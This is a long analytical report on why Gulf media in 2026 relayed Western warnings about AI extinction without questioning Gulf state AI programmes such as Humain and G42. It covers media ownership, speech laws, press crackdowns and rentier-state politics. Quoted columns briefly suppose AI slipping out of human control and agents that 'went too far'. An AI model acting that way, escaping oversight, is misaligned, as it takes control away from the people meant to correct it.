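The two columns appeared only two weeks apart but differ in emphasis. In *AI: Humanity's greatest opportunity or its most dangerous gamble?* (2026), published on 17 September, Rafizadeh begins with growing concern, writing that years of optimism have given way to the question of what happens if AI becomes better than people at improving itself. According to the caption under the main picture, "strong, internationally coordinated safeguards" are needed before the technology becomes hard to govern. *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* (2026), published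 on 1 October, also starts with AI improving itself but moves on to the benefits, such as solutions to problems that might otherwise take humanity centuries. The doomsday risks "must be taken seriously", according to the picture caption, but the column is about the hopeful case.

The two views are compatible. Most of the researchers who fear superintelligence also think it could do enormous good, which is largely why they find the race so hard to stop. Rafizadeh had also written about dangerous uses of AI in an earlier column, *From classrooms to combat zones, the dual use of AI*. He asked who would be responsible if a military system misidentified its target and killed innocent people, which is a wartime version of Trabulsi's question.

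*Man versus machine in the age of AI* (Chebaro, 2026), by the British-Lebanese journalist Mohamed Chebaro, appeared in Arab News a day before the first of these columns. Chebaro quotes Coxon's statement that AI developers are "genuinely frightened" and asks whether a U-turn is still possible. He then imagines asking people in the street, who worry about job security and what unregulated technology companies are doing to their children. He is probably right that these concerns come to mind more readily than extinction, but they also easily lead a writer from extinction to other subjects, as they did al-Shamrani.

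*The Dilemma of Unchecked Technology* (2026), an opinion piece published in Asharq Al-Awsat's English edition on 2 October, was more philosophical. It compares humanity's relationship with technology to a sorcerer's with magic, raises the possibility of a "catastrophic reversal", and describes dread mixed with the general awe at AI. It isn't clear whether its author lives in the Gulf, so it can't safely be counted as local commentary either.

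### Seventeen items and no domestic challenge

The table sorts the articles by the three levels of debate, with a separate row for opinion that did not clearly come from the Gulf. It counts Al Majalla's cover and its accompanying article as one item.

| Level | Items | Where they appeared | Found to question a Gulf programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed warning or explainer | 9 | Saudi-owned media 7, UAE 1, Kuwait 1 | 0 |
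| Local commentary | 4 | Saudi Arabia 2, Bahrain 2 | 0 |
| Opinion by writers based elsewhere, or whose base is unclear | 4 | Saudi-owned media 4 | 0 |
| Domestic challenge | 0 | None found | Not applicable |

The sample includes only what the searches found, and its zeros are less reliable than its other numbers. The sorting relied on headlines, summaries and opening passages, so it could have missed a remark about Humain or G42 near the end of a column. The searches targeted coverage of the extinction warnings, not specifically criticism of Gulf AI companies, which might appear in a specialist newsletter, on social media or in an article that never mentions Coxon. No search targeted Oman or Qatar, so their absence is very weak evidence that newspapers there ignored the warnings. Thirteen of the 17 items come from Saudi-owned media, which reflects the choice of searches as much as the region's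 coverage. The latest item dates from 11 October, and newspapers surely kept writing about AI after that.

The positive findings are firmer, because one article is enough to show that something could be published. Editors in four Gulf states printed the claim that AI might kill everyone. A Saudi columnist asked who would stop an AI agent that went too far, and a Bahraini columnist accused the industry's leaders of serving Satan. A ban on the subject of extinction therefore can't explain why these articles left out Gulf programmes.

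Gulf columnists had worried about loss of control before September 2026. In *Will artificial intelligence turn against us?*, written five years before ChatGPT, Fahad Al-Ahmadi (2017), a columnist for the Saudi newspaper Al-Riyadh, warned that machines might outsmart people and slip out of their control, and that humans could then become "slaves of another species". Two months before Coxon resigned, Arab News' *The unpredictable horizon of the Singularity* (2026) discussed the moment when AI might surpass human intelligence and develop beyond human understanding or control. The September warnings gave columnists a new occasion to write about the subject, and possibly many more readers. It is impossible to tell how much local commentary increased, because nobody has counted the earlier columns.

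Arab News has also published an undated opinion piece, *Superintelligent AI is coming and Saudi Arabia is ready*, that discusses superintelligence and names a Gulf programme. Its author, Yousef Khalili, praises the kingdom for building its own AI systems and securing large infrastructure deals. If superintelligence emerges by 2028, he writes, the Middle East will be a leader and not just a witness. Khalili is an executive at Quant, a company that develops AI "digital employees", so his enthusiasm is unsurprising. But he takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously and considers what it means for Saudi Arabia's own plans, a connection missing from the 17 articles. He concludes that it would be good for the kingdom.

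## Who owns Gulf media, and what can a critic be punished for?

The Saudi Research and Media Group (SRMG) published ten of the 17 articles in the sample from September and October 2026. The Saudi state controls SRMG through its sovereign wealth fund, which also backs Humain. An Arab News journalist who asked who can switch off Humain's agents would therefore be questioning a sister company of the newspaper. The newspaper is also based in a country where an economist received a 15-year prison sentence after criticising an earlier state flagship. A journalist writing about a researcher leaving Anthropic would not be questioning a sister company or a state flagship.

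### The owners

State Media Monitor, a research project on state influence over the media, traces SRMG's ownership in *Saudi Research and Media Group (SRMG)* (2026). Investment funds managed by an arm of Saudi National Bank hold the controlling stake, and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund, ultimately controls the bank. SRMG's shares trade on the Saudi stock exchange and it publishes its accounts, but no editorial charter, ombudsman or outside regulator protects its journalists from the owner. SRMG publishes Arab News, Asharq Al-Awsat, Al-Eqtisadiah and Al Majalla. According to State Media Monitor, its outlets avoid criticism of the Saudi leadership and of core state policy.

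The fund controls television more directly. In September 2025 it bought 54% of MBC Group, one of the Arab world's most influential broadcasters, for about $2 billion, according to State Media Monitor's *Middle East Broadcasting Center (MBC)* (2026). The seller, another state holding company, had acquired its stake after the 2017 anti-corruption campaign, in which the authorities detained MBC's founder at a Riyadh hotel. The news channels Al Arabiya and Al Hadath are associated with MBC. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund, so he oversees both the largest Saudi media groups and the country's AI investments.

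In Abu Dhabi, media and AI interests overlap within one family. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president of the UAE and a brother of the president, controls International Media Investments (IMI), which owns The National, according to State Media Monitor's *International Media Investments (IMI)* (2026). Another brother, Sheikh Tahnoun, heads G42. IMI also took over Sky News Arabia in 2026. The British broadcaster Sky had owned half of the channel, with a formal editorial firewall, but now only licenses its name, according to State Media Monitor's *Sky News Arabia* (2026). Dubai's government owns the publisher of Emarat Al Youm, which carried the extinction warning in its lifestyle section, according to State Media Monitor's *Dubai Media Incorporated (DMI)* (2026).

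Qatar funds Al Jazeera, which has often annoyed neighbouring countries. Reporters Without Borders' *Annual Report 2004* (2004) describes how Saudi, Lebanese and Kuwaiti investors launched Al Arabiya to compete with it. The Saudi government disliked Al Jazeera at the time for giving airtime to the monarchy's opponents. Such rivalries continue. During the 2026 war with Iran, the UAE blocked social media accounts, including Al Arabiya's, according to *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent* (2026) by the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group. Rivalry could in theory make up for timid reporting at home, since Al Jazeera has much less reason than Arab News to avoid criticising Humain.

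Kuwait's daily newspapers are privately owned, but an owner needs a licence and must remain a Kuwaiti citizen to keep it. In August 2025 the authorities revoked the licences of the newspaper Al-Sabah and its television channel after stripping their owner and editor-in-chief of his citizenship. In April 2026 the Ministry of Information referred seven media outlets to prosecutors over inaccurate or unverified news. Mansoor Al-Muhareb, a Kuwaiti blogger in exile, told the Committee to Protect Journalists there had been "a margin for press freedom" until May 2024, when the emir suspended parliament.

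### How control reaches the page

In Saudi Arabia, officials have a hand in appointing editors-in-chief, who are then legally responsible for everything their outlets publish, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *In Saudi Arabia, Covering the Khashoggi Murder Is a State Affair*. CPJ's *10 Most Censored Countries*, available on Refworld, reported that the Saudi authorities could already appoint and fire senior editors at will in 2012. An editor who owes the job to officials, and who may have to answer in court for a columnist's opinions, has good reason to cut a doubtful paragraph without being asked, so an owner or minister doesn't have to read every article before it appears.

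Licensing also gives governments power over media companies. In January 2026 the UAE merged its media regulator, government media office and state news agency into a National Media Authority, which answers to the cabinet. According to State Media Monitor's *UAE*, the authority licenses and monitors outlets and handles the government's messaging. A newspaper that contradicts an official statement about AI could therefore be contradicting the body that renews its licence.

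Some Gulf media companies also depend partly on state money. SRMG lost 366 million riyals (almost $100 million) in 2025, partly because of weaker advertising and public relations work, and state-linked customers have since become more important to it. In April 2026 it announced two agreements with a government authority and won a contract to run the culture ministry's television channel. It had earlier agreed to help a PIF property company with what State Media Monitor calls "cultural and national narrative-building". Dubai Media relies on advertising and a government subsidy that covers less than half of its budget. Neither company's profile describes a government withdrawing advertising over an unwelcome article, but a publisher with state customers would consider that risk.

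Foreign journalists also need the state's permission to live in the Gulf. Citizens make up less than a tenth of the UAE's population, according to Women Journalists Without Chains' *UAE*, and the authorities may bar journalists who criticise them or arrest them after they arrive. In 2011 the Saudi government told a foreign correspondent to leave after disputing a report on a protest, without giving details of the supposed error, according to a country profile on Refworld. An English-language technology reporter in Dubai on an employer's visa could lose the right to live there along with the job. Kuwait and Bahrain have recently created a similar threat for their own nationals by stripping people of citizenship.

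Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranks 180 countries and territories by press freedom every year, and the Gulf states rank far apart. The New Arab's *Post-Assad Syria sees improvement in press freedoms amid worldwide decline* lists the 2026 results.

| State | RSF rank, 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 75 | up 4 |
| Oman | 127 | up 7 |
| Kuwait | 136 | down 8 |
| UAE | 158 | up 6 |
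| Bahrain | 170 | down 13 |
| Saudi Arabia | 176 | down 14 |

Saudi Arabia fell in RSF's press freedom ranking because of repeated violence against journalists in 2025, including the execution of the columnist Turki al-Jasser, according to an RSF statement on ReliefWeb. Qatar ranks a hundred places higher, but RSF still describes reporting on its domestic politics as a "real challenge". Criticism of the state AI company Qai from within Qatar would probably count as domestic politics, so Qatar's lead over its neighbours may be smaller on this subject than in the overall ranking.

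### A test with 1.2 million articles

*Artificial intelligence-driven insights into Arab media's sustainable development goals coverage* (Alsuhaibani, 2025) offers a rough test of whether newspapers write what governments want, which facts about shareholders can't show. The study draws on more than 1.2 million Arabic articles published from 2010 to 2024 by news sites in ten Arab countries, including every Gulf state except Bahrain. Language models picked out articles about the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN members adopted in 2015, and sorted them by goal with 87% accuracy.

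For four countries, Alsuhaibani compared the five goals that the media covered most with the five that stood out in an index of official progress. Health, education and poverty appeared on both lists in the UAE, only health did in Saudi Arabia, and no goal did in Egypt or Morocco. This overlap seems a poor measure of how closely media follow the state. It would suggest that Emirati media do so closely and Saudi media hardly at all, yet RSF ranks Saudi Arabia 176th for press freedom.

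Chance explains most of the pattern. Two lists of five goals picked at random from 17 share about 1.5 goals on average, and they share three or more about 12% of the time. The Saudi result is therefore roughly what we would expect from two unrelated lists, and the Emirati result is only mildly surprising.

The index is also a poor guide to what a government wants newspapers to cover, because it partly reflects how well a country is doing on each goal. A loyal editor might write most about a goal the country was still struggling to meet. Alsuhaibani did not examine media ownership or press freedom, and warns against treating the overlaps as cause and effect.

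Industry, innovation and infrastructure, the goal closest to AI, was in the official top five for both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not among the five most covered goals in either country. Saudi media wrote more about education, and Emirati media about justice and institutions. Newspapers that simply amplified official successes would presumably have given that goal more space. The study doesn't rule out strong state influence on what newspapers avoid, since it measured which subjects they covered, not whether they criticised anyone.

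### What a critic could be charged with

The UAE's main speech law is the *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (UAE Legislation, 2021). Article 52 covers false news and also reports "contrary to what has been announced officially", and the interests it protects include "the national economy". The minimum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000. Both minimums double if the report turns public opinion against a state body or appears during a crisis. It's unclear, at least in the English text, whether a report that contradicts an official announcement must also do some harm to be punishable.

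Suppose that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute announced that a new Falcon model was safe to release, and a blogger in Sharjah wrote that her own tests suggested otherwise. Her report would contradict an official announcement, and a prosecutor could say that it damaged a national industry. Article 25 might also apply. It provides for up to five years in prison for publishing material intended to damage the "reputation, prestige, or dignity" of the state or its institutions. She could reply that she intended only to make the model safer, but it is hard to predict whether a judge would agree, and most people would not want to take the risk.

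The decree-law would be even more dangerous for an insider. Much of the American debate in September 2026 began with employees such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Article 8 sets a minimum of five years in prison for anyone who reveals a company's confidential data online without permission, and Article 7 sets a minimum of seven years for confidential government data. Coxon and Hubinger mostly published opinions, which these articles would not cover. But an engineer at G42 who supported a warning with internal test results would risk years in prison as well as their career.

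Leaving the country may not protect a critic, because the decree-law also applies to some acts committed abroad, including those that affect the UAE's interests. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes the case of the poet Abdul Rahman al-Qaradawi, who criticised the governments of Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia in a social media post while in Syria. Lebanon detained him at its border and in January 2025 sent him to the UAE, which has not disclosed where it is holding him. For several offences under the decree-law, however, including those in Articles 25 and 52, prosecutors may accept a payment and drop the case.

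Long before anyone in the UAE was building AI, the country's 1980 press law banned publishing information that could damage the economy, according to Fanack's *Media in UAE*. Saudi Arabia's public prosecution has also described protecting the national economy as an aim of the 2007 Anti-Cyber Crime Law, according to Saudi Gazette's *Anti-Cyber Crime Law aims to protect the national economy* (2022). The law allows up to five years in prison for online material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy.

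The Saudi counter-terrorism law of 2017 is harsher. The English text in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, SAMA's *Combating Terrorism Crimes and their Financing Law* (2017), counts as terrorism any act intended to "disturb public order" or "undermine state reputation or status". The Saudi human rights organisation ALQST, however, says in its critique *New Saudi terrorism law* that the 2017 law dropped the words about reputation. ALQST adds that the definition doesn't require violence, so peaceful acts can fall under it with or without those words. Under a separate article, in SAMA's *Article 30* (2017), anyone who challenges the king or crown prince "in his religion or justice" faces five to ten years in prison. When the law came out, Human Rights Watch objected that it treated criticism of the crown prince as terrorism.

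A question about Humain's off-switch might touch on the crown prince's judgement, though not his religion, because he chairs the fund behind the company. A careful lawyer could probably write an article about Humain that broke none of these laws, but few columnists have a lawyer to consult, and the wording is too vague for anyone to be sure what is prohibited.

Qatar's 2014 cybercrime law uses similarly broad terms, such as "social values" and "public order". Bahraini prosecutors have relied on charges such as "inciting sedition" and "spreading false news", which come from the penal code and the anti-terrorism law. For that reason, according to critics cited by CPJ, removing prison sentences from parts of Bahrain's press law did little to protect journalists. Oman's constitution guarantees free expression within the law and with respect for "public order and societal values", in the words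 of Oman Observer's *Oman advances 7 places in global press freedom index* (2026).

### The war of 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 made all of this stricter. Gulf governments warned the public against spreading rumours or sharing footage of Iranian attacks, and by May they had detained more than 1,000 people, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf states* (2026), the source for most of this table.

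| State | Arrests over wartime speech | New law or order |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | At least 375 announced | Ban on circulating unconfirmed content |
| Qatar | 313 announced | Warning against rumours and unverified clips |
| Bahrain | 47 announced; more than 303 according to rights groups | Ban on filming military sites; no appeal against loss of nationality |
| Kuwait | 33 announced; 204 people tried | Up to ten years for "false rumours" about the military; more grounds for removing nationality |
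| Saudi Arabia | None announced; at least 3 found by Amnesty | Order to rely only on official sources |
| Oman | None announced | Warning against unverified information |

A Bahraini court sentenced the photojournalist Sayed Baqer Al-Kamel to ten years for filming a residential area after an apparent strike. The rules also covered private messages. In the UAE, a person can be liable just for forwarding a misleading report on WhatsApp, according to Daraj's *The Gulf States in Wartime* (2026).

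Most of these measures concern missiles and bases, but they also meant that people were supposed to wait for an official statement about the physical safety of AI infrastructure. A resident who filmed and posted a video of smoke over the Amazon data centres that Iran hit in March would have risked arrest.

Kuwait's new nationality rules could apply more broadly. Since April 2026, the state has been able to revoke the citizenship of a person who has promoted principles liable to undermine the country's "economic, social, or political system". If Kuwait ever builds a state AI company like Humain, criticising it could conceivably count as undermining the economic system.

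Wartime rules may also outlast the war. CPJ notes that Bahrain's 2011 emergency left behind a system of censorship, and that a 2014 Saudi counter-terrorism law kept peaceful dissent a crime long after the moment that prompted it. Editors printed the extinction warnings of September 2026 even though their newsrooms had been working under the new restrictions for half a year.

### Essam al-Zamil and the Aramco sale

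The closest precedent for a domestic challenge to an AI programme is the case of Essam al-Zamil, a Saudi businessman and economist with about 844,000 Twitter followers, who was able to criticise economic policy in public for ten years. He blogged about the government's economic decisions from 2007 and wrote a column for the Saudi newspaper Makkah from 2013, on subjects such as the country's reliance on oil and the shortage of private-sector jobs, according to CPJ's *Essam al-Zamil*.

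In 2017 al-Zamil turned to the plan to sell shares in Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which was central to Mohammed bin Salman's programme to diversify the economy away from oil. The prince had suggested the company was worth $2 trillion. Al-Zamil argued that it could reach that value only if the sale included the country's oil reserves, The Express Tribune reported. He added that the economy would suffer if Saudi Arabia sold the reserves and then failed to diversify. He also thought the public should have a say, and that the government should not sell oil reserves unless everyone agreed, Middle East Eye reported.

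The authorities arrested al-Zamil on 12 September 2017, on his return from an economics conference in the United States. He spent more than a year in custody before prosecutors charged him on 1 October 2018. By then the government had called off the share sale, according to an August 2018 Reuters report, but it later revived the plan and sold a small stake in December 2019. In October 2020 a court sentenced al-Zamil to 15 years. He was still in prison in September 2025, according to Sanad's *Eight Years of Detention* (2025).

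Al-Zamil's criticism of the Aramco sale was probably not the only reason for his arrest. The charges ALQST lists include "attacking and discrediting policies and decisions of the State", but also membership of the Muslim Brotherhood, incitement to demonstrate and contact with a Qatari during the boycott of Qatar. Al-Zamil had expressed support for the Arab Spring, and in the same weeks the police detained dozens of clerics, academics and writers, most of whom had said nothing about Aramco. Several news outlets linked his arrest to the tweets, and Human Rights Watch later attributed it to his doubts about the sale. But the case doesn't prove that economic criticism alone would have led to prison.

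Even so, several of the charges would worry a Saudi AI researcher. One was that al-Zamil had met foreign diplomats and offered them "analyses and opinions" without asking permission. A frank conversation with a foreign AI safety institute about Humain's testing could look much the same. Another was insulting Egypt and the UAE, so writing about Abu Dhabi's AI programme instead of Riyadh's would not necessarily have been safe. Emirati law similarly punishes "offending of foreign countries" with at least six months in prison or a fine. Such rules make it harder for the press in one Gulf state to publish criticism of a rival that the rival's own press avoids.

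Al-Zamil's polite manner didn't protect him either. The Independent's *Saudi Arabia arrests economist on terror charges* described him as a "mild-mannered number cruncher" who pointed out flaws in the government's plans. A Saudi scholar in Britain told the newspaper that an educated critic with statistics bothers the authorities more than insults do. If that is right, the people best qualified to question an AI programme, those who can find the mistake in a safety evaluation, are also the most at risk of punishment.

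The comparison is limited because Al-Zamil disputed a figure that the crown prince had put forward, while someone who asked about an off-switch could present the question as help for a national project. But Humain's case may become more like Aramco's with time. Arab News titled its feature on the company *From launch to IPO*, and once a share sale approaches, anyone who published doubts about the safety of Humain's systems would also be questioning its share price.

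### Self-censorship, and the AI desk

Journalists in the Gulf describe leaving things out. An anonymous correspondent in Qatar told CPJ that wartime pressure had led several journalists and columnists to stop reporting or posting on social media. A journalist in Riyadh told Amnesty International that "no one speaks openly about what is happening". Al Manassa reported that an influencer in the UAE deleted a video of missile fragments outside her apartment and wrote that the authorities "control the narrative". Mira Al Hussein, a Gulf specialist at the University of Edinburgh, said that outlets must make sure they have permission before publishing on certain issues.

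None of this testimony comes from a technology or business desk, and nearly all of it concerns the war, so we can only infer whether a reporter who covers G42 feels the same pressure in an ordinary week. A survey could help, but the Emirati decree-law that may cause self-censorship also makes it harder to measure. Under Article 47, anyone who runs an online questionnaire without a permit risks prison or a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams.

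It is hard to tell from a newspaper whether its editor deleted a paragraph about Humain out of fear or never thought of including one, because the published page would be the same.

Gulf editors' discussions of AI among themselves are better documented. Arab News' *AI is here, now what?* (2025) reports on a round table that the newspaper held in Dubai with a government foundation. The editor of The National and the head of the television channel Asharq News took part. Speakers raised concerns about fabricated images, untrained reporters and newsrooms with no AI policy. The co-founder of an AI company said that AI "must include a kill switch". Mazen Hayek, a media strategist, called it "inconceivable" that Arab consumers should face significant risks "with no regulatory shield".

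Hayek's complaint goes further than anything in the September sample, because only governments in the region could provide such a shield. He did not name any of them, but spoke instead about the foreign companies that own the platforms, and said that the region had "zero control" over the technology it uses. Arab News then cited Humain as a step in the right direction. In this account the danger comes from abroad, and a state AI company is part of the protection against it. An editor who sincerely believes this may never think of running an article about the dangers of Humain, and so would not need to censor one.

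### No known prosecution for criticising AI

Nobody is publicly known to have been punished in the Gulf for criticising AI as such, and neither CPJ nor Amnesty lists a case. Amnesty's account of the war does mention AI, but only because the authorities pursued people for circulating AI-made content that they considered misleading. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems, because CPJ believes that many arrests never become public, and nobody has made a domestic challenge that a state could punish.

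The laws fit the pattern of the September coverage. They protect Gulf states, rulers and economies, not Anthropic, so they give an editor little reason to leave out Coxon's warning. Article 52 also mentions reports that "spread terror among people", which could have been stretched to cover a headline about human extinction. Yet Emarat Al Youm, a newspaper owned by the government of Dubai, printed such a headline.

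Coverage looks different when a Gulf government wants to suppress a story. In 2026 Kuwaiti authorities banned publication of details about certain state security cases, including that of Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, a Kuwaiti-American journalist whom they held for 52 days after he shared a video of an American jet crashing. International media covered his detention widely, but according to CPJ, Kuwaiti media did not cover it.

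Fear of punishment is a plausible explanation for the lack of domestic challenge, but a poor one for any lack of interest in the foreign debate. It can't fully explain even the lack of domestic challenge, because people beyond the reach of these laws have also said little about the subject. *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait's AI Partnership*, published by ECDHR, a human rights organisation in Brussels, criticises a 2025 agreement between Saudi and Kuwaiti AI associations. It objects that Saudi Arabia's AI rules are mostly non-binding and that governments could use the technology to find and track their critics. It does not ask whether anyone could lose control of the systems, though ECDHR's staff could have raised the question without risking prison in the Gulf. The omission is unsurprising in a paper about human rights, but it suggests that repealing the speech laws would not by itself start a debate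 about catastrophic risk.

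## Why do so few independent experts or groups question Gulf AI programmes?

A critic needs a salary, colleagues and somewhere to publish, as well as the courage to risk prosecution. In the United States, non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute have campaigned on catastrophic risk for years, and an engineer who resigns from one AI company can find work at another. The Gulf has very few such non-profits, and most of its AI experts work for the state or for companies that depend on it. Political scientists usually trace this dependence to oil.

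### What oil money does to politics

Economists call income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, "rent". A rentier state lives mainly on such income. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set out four conditions for a rentier state. Rent dominates the economy. It comes from abroad, so the country can live on it without much productive industry at home. Only a few people generate the wealth, while the rest distribute or spend it. The government is the main recipient of the rent. The Arab oil states of the time met all four conditions easily, since oil brought in more than 90% of government revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3% of the workforce.

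Taxes are central to the political side of the theory. The economist Beblawi traced the beginnings of democracy to a bargain in which taxpayers demanded a say in return for their money. A ruler who sells oil to foreigners doesn't need that bargain. "With virtually no taxes, citizens are far less demanding," he wrote, and a government budget becomes little more than a promise to spend.

The spending then makes citizens dependent on the government. In Beblawi's account, the government employs almost any citizen who wants a job, buys land at inflated prices and awards contracts as favours. Merchants profit from exclusive rights to sell foreign brands. A citizen can also act as a *kafil*, or sponsor, lending his name to a foreigner who wants to do business in return for a share of the proceeds. Beblawi pictured the economy as layers of rentiers with the state at the top. Most people in such a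 system can earn far more by getting closer to the government than by organising against it.

Later scholars broadly accepted rentier state theory but disputed its picture of a passive society. In *A Theory of "Late Rentierism" in the Arab States of the Gulf*, Gray (2011) argued that the theory still broadly held but had not been updated to reflect changes in the region. His "late" rentier states remain undemocratic, but they respond to public opinion, plan decades ahead and run companies like entrepreneurs. This describes Abu Dhabi's AI programme fairly well. Moritz, in *Slick operators*, studied Qatar, Bahrain and Oman after the Arab uprisings of 2011 and disputed the idea that rents bring political stagnation.

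In *When rentier patronage breaks down*, Hertog (2025) writes that governments can also no longer offer posts to many young citizens, who have to compete with low-paid migrants for jobs in private firms. Hertog treats these "outsiders" as a new social class and links them to the unrest since the late 2000s.

The theory's claim about tax has turned out to be its weakest part. No Gulf state had a value added tax when Hertog (2013) surveyed the region in *The private sector and reform in the Gulf Cooperation Council*. Saudi Arabia has since introduced one, and tripled it to 15% in 2020, without giving its citizens an elected parliament. Public jobs and contracts probably do more than low taxes to discourage organised demands on the state.

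### From oil to AI

The state plays at least as large a role in AI as in the rest of the economy. AI start-ups across the Middle East had raised about $700 million by November 2024, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut. A few months later, Saudi authorities announced $14.9 billion of AI projects at a single conference in Riyadh. Some of that money may never be spent, but private investors in the region clearly couldn't finance a programme of that size.

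Governments are also the main customers. In 2024 the UAE appointed 22 chief AI officers to bodies including the police and the electricity supplier (Arafeh 2025, *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). Governments regulate the technology as well, mostly through non-binding guidelines. The same people often hold several of these roles. An Emirati security official who thought G42's systems were dangerous would have to take the matter to the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun, who also chairs the company.

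Foreign partners might have asked harder questions, but Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, expects little pressure from Washington. The American deals include only commercial-grade security safeguards, and the Trump administration is more interested in keeping the Gulf away from Chinese technology than in questioning its AI programmes.

Data centres could reproduce the economics of oil. If the Abu Dhabi campus works as planned, foreign companies will pay for computing power, a company under the president's brother will receive much of the money, and a fairly small staff will run the buildings. Beblawi counted location among the natural advantages that can earn rent, and the Gulf attracts data centres mainly with its energy, land and capital. The comparison isn't exact, because a data centre needs constant reinvestment and may lose money. But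 this income would give citizens no more leverage over the government than oil revenue did.

### Experts, contractors and foreign staff

The people best able to question an AI programme are those who understand the technology, and Gulf states train many of them. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (Albous, Stephens and Al-Jayyousi, 2025) reports SDAIA's claim to have trained 779,000 Saudis in data and AI skills by May 2025. Only 9,775 of them were specialists and 260 were scientists. If those labels mean what they seem to, the programme produced at most a few hundred people able to judge whether a model was safe to release, and they were trained by the authority that promotes AI. Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI trains researchers to a higher level, but it is also a state university. Governments also pay for many of the conferences where these people meet, such as the Global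 AI Summit in Riyadh, which SDAIA organises.

Public money doesn't rule out criticism. The same study criticises state programmes, though all three of its authors work at public institutions, in Kuwait, Dubai and Bahrain. They examined 47 AI initiatives and found that 13 did not properly combine the technology with the skills and rules needed to use it. They also warned that the region was producing a small research elite and a mass of quickly trained practitioners, with little to connect the two. But this criticism is about how to make the programmes succeed, so an official could welcome it. Officials would find it harder to welcome a paper arguing that Humain should delay a product until outsiders had tested it.

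Researchers in California often depend on AI companies for money too, but unlike those in the Gulf, they can turn to a rival company, a foundation or a university that the government doesn't control.

Private business might have provided such an alternative. Gulf merchants had a strong tradition of collective action before oil, but Hertog wrote in 2013 that in recent decades they had "kept their heads below the parapet" or publicly supported the rulers. He found that government spending drives the growth of private firms, directly through contracts or indirectly through the wages of public employees. A cybersecurity company in Riyadh that discovered a flaw in Humain's software could sell Humain the repair, but if it published the flaw instead, it might lose the most important customer in its market. Some families now own enough abroad to survive without the government for a while, yet Hertog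 found that business mostly used its influence on economic policy to defend existing arrangements.

Few employees of private firms are citizens, according to figures in *GCC*, from the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme (GLMM). The last column is the total minus foreign workers.

| State | Foreigners among private-sector workers | Citizens in the private sector |
|---|---|---|
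| Qatar | 99.4% | about 10,000 |
| Kuwait | 95.8% | about 74,000 |
| Bahrain (2023) | 81.9% | about 102,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 79.7% | about 2.4 million |
| Oman | 78.0% | about 405,000 |
| UAE | No figure | No figure |

The figures are for 2024, except Bahrain's. Among the states with figures, Qatar and Kuwait come closest to Beblawi's description. At the end of that year, 375,847 Kuwaitis, about 84% of those employed, had government jobs, according to GLMM. Saudi Arabia fits much less well. Private firms employ 2.4 million Saudis, so the claim that citizens simply work for the state is out of date there, although many of those firms depend on state contracts.

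Foreign engineers have a different problem because the sponsorship system has traditionally tied their right to live in the country to an employer. The Migration Policy Institute explains that Gulf governments also drew a firm line between nationals, who share in the oil income, and foreigners, who don't. The rules for foreigners are loosening. According to DW, Saudi Arabia introduced a visa scheme for skilled workers in 2025 and decided to let foreigners own property from 2026. But a policy brief from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, still recommends letting skilled foreigners change employers in occupations with shortages, which suggests that many can't do so freely.

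A foreign machine-learning engineer who becomes worried about a project in Abu Dhabi can also leave. Leaving is much easier than starting a public argument for someone who never expected to stay permanently, and the project then loses the person who noticed the problem.

### Unions, parties and professional bodies

People who share a worry can protect each other by forming an organisation, but Gulf governments restrict this in different ways. None of the six has legal political parties. Kuwait has tolerated blocs in parliament, and Bahrain permitted "political societies" until it dissolved the main opposition ones in 2016 and 2017. Saudi Arabia and the UAE ban independent trade unions. Unions operate legally in Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, and Hertog noted in a 2025 article that labour organisations representing citizen outsiders have started to show solidarity with migrant workers.

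Professional associations matter more for AI, because engineers and lawyers can speak with authority on technical risk without forming a political party. These associations generally need a government licence. In 2011 the Emirati authorities dissolved the elected boards of the national associations of jurists and teachers after both associations joined an appeal for political reform. Anyone wanting to start an independent society of AI engineers in the UAE would have to take that precedent into account.

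Losing the state's favour can also be expensive. Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* uses the term "citizenship rents" for the jobs, subsidies and benefits that Gulf states give their nationals. In Kuwait, public wages and subsidies alone took up 71% of the 2020/21 budget. Kuwait has revoked the nationality of thousands of people since 2024, and people who lose their nationality can also lose their livelihood.

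### The successor to oil

Fear and dependence are only part of the explanation, because many people in the Gulf want the AI programmes to succeed. Developmental optimism is the belief that state-led modernisation will secure the country's future, and people who hold it see large technical projects as proof of national competence.

AI is the latest successor to oil that Gulf governments have announced. In 2008 Bahrain's Economic Vision 2030 called for a knowledge economy "driven by a thriving private sector", and Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia published similar plans. By 2013, according to Hertog, private firms had contributed little to that goal. The Saudi finance minister's promise to export data instead of oil therefore repeats an older hope. The UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 is as ambitious, and according to Arafeh its key objective is to make the country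 a global leader in the field.

These statements make doubts about AI more awkward to voice than, say, complaints about the cost of a new metro line. Someone who writes that AI may be too dangerous to build at this speed is also casting doubt on how the country will earn its living, and perhaps on whether its engineers can be trusted with advanced technology. Others may take that as disloyalty, or as a habitual fear of new machines. Saudi prosecutors did treat doubt about economic plans as a matter of loyalty when they charged Essam al-Zamil with discrediting state policy, though he faced other charges too. It is harder to say how ordinary readers would react.

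The optimism has some basis. Gulf citizens have watched their governments build cities, airports and hospitals within two generations. Beblawi, who did not admire the system, described its public services as usually adequate and sometimes excellent. SMEX, a severe critic, sees a case for developing AI models in the region because Western systems handle Arabic dialects badly and often remove legitimate Arabic posts.

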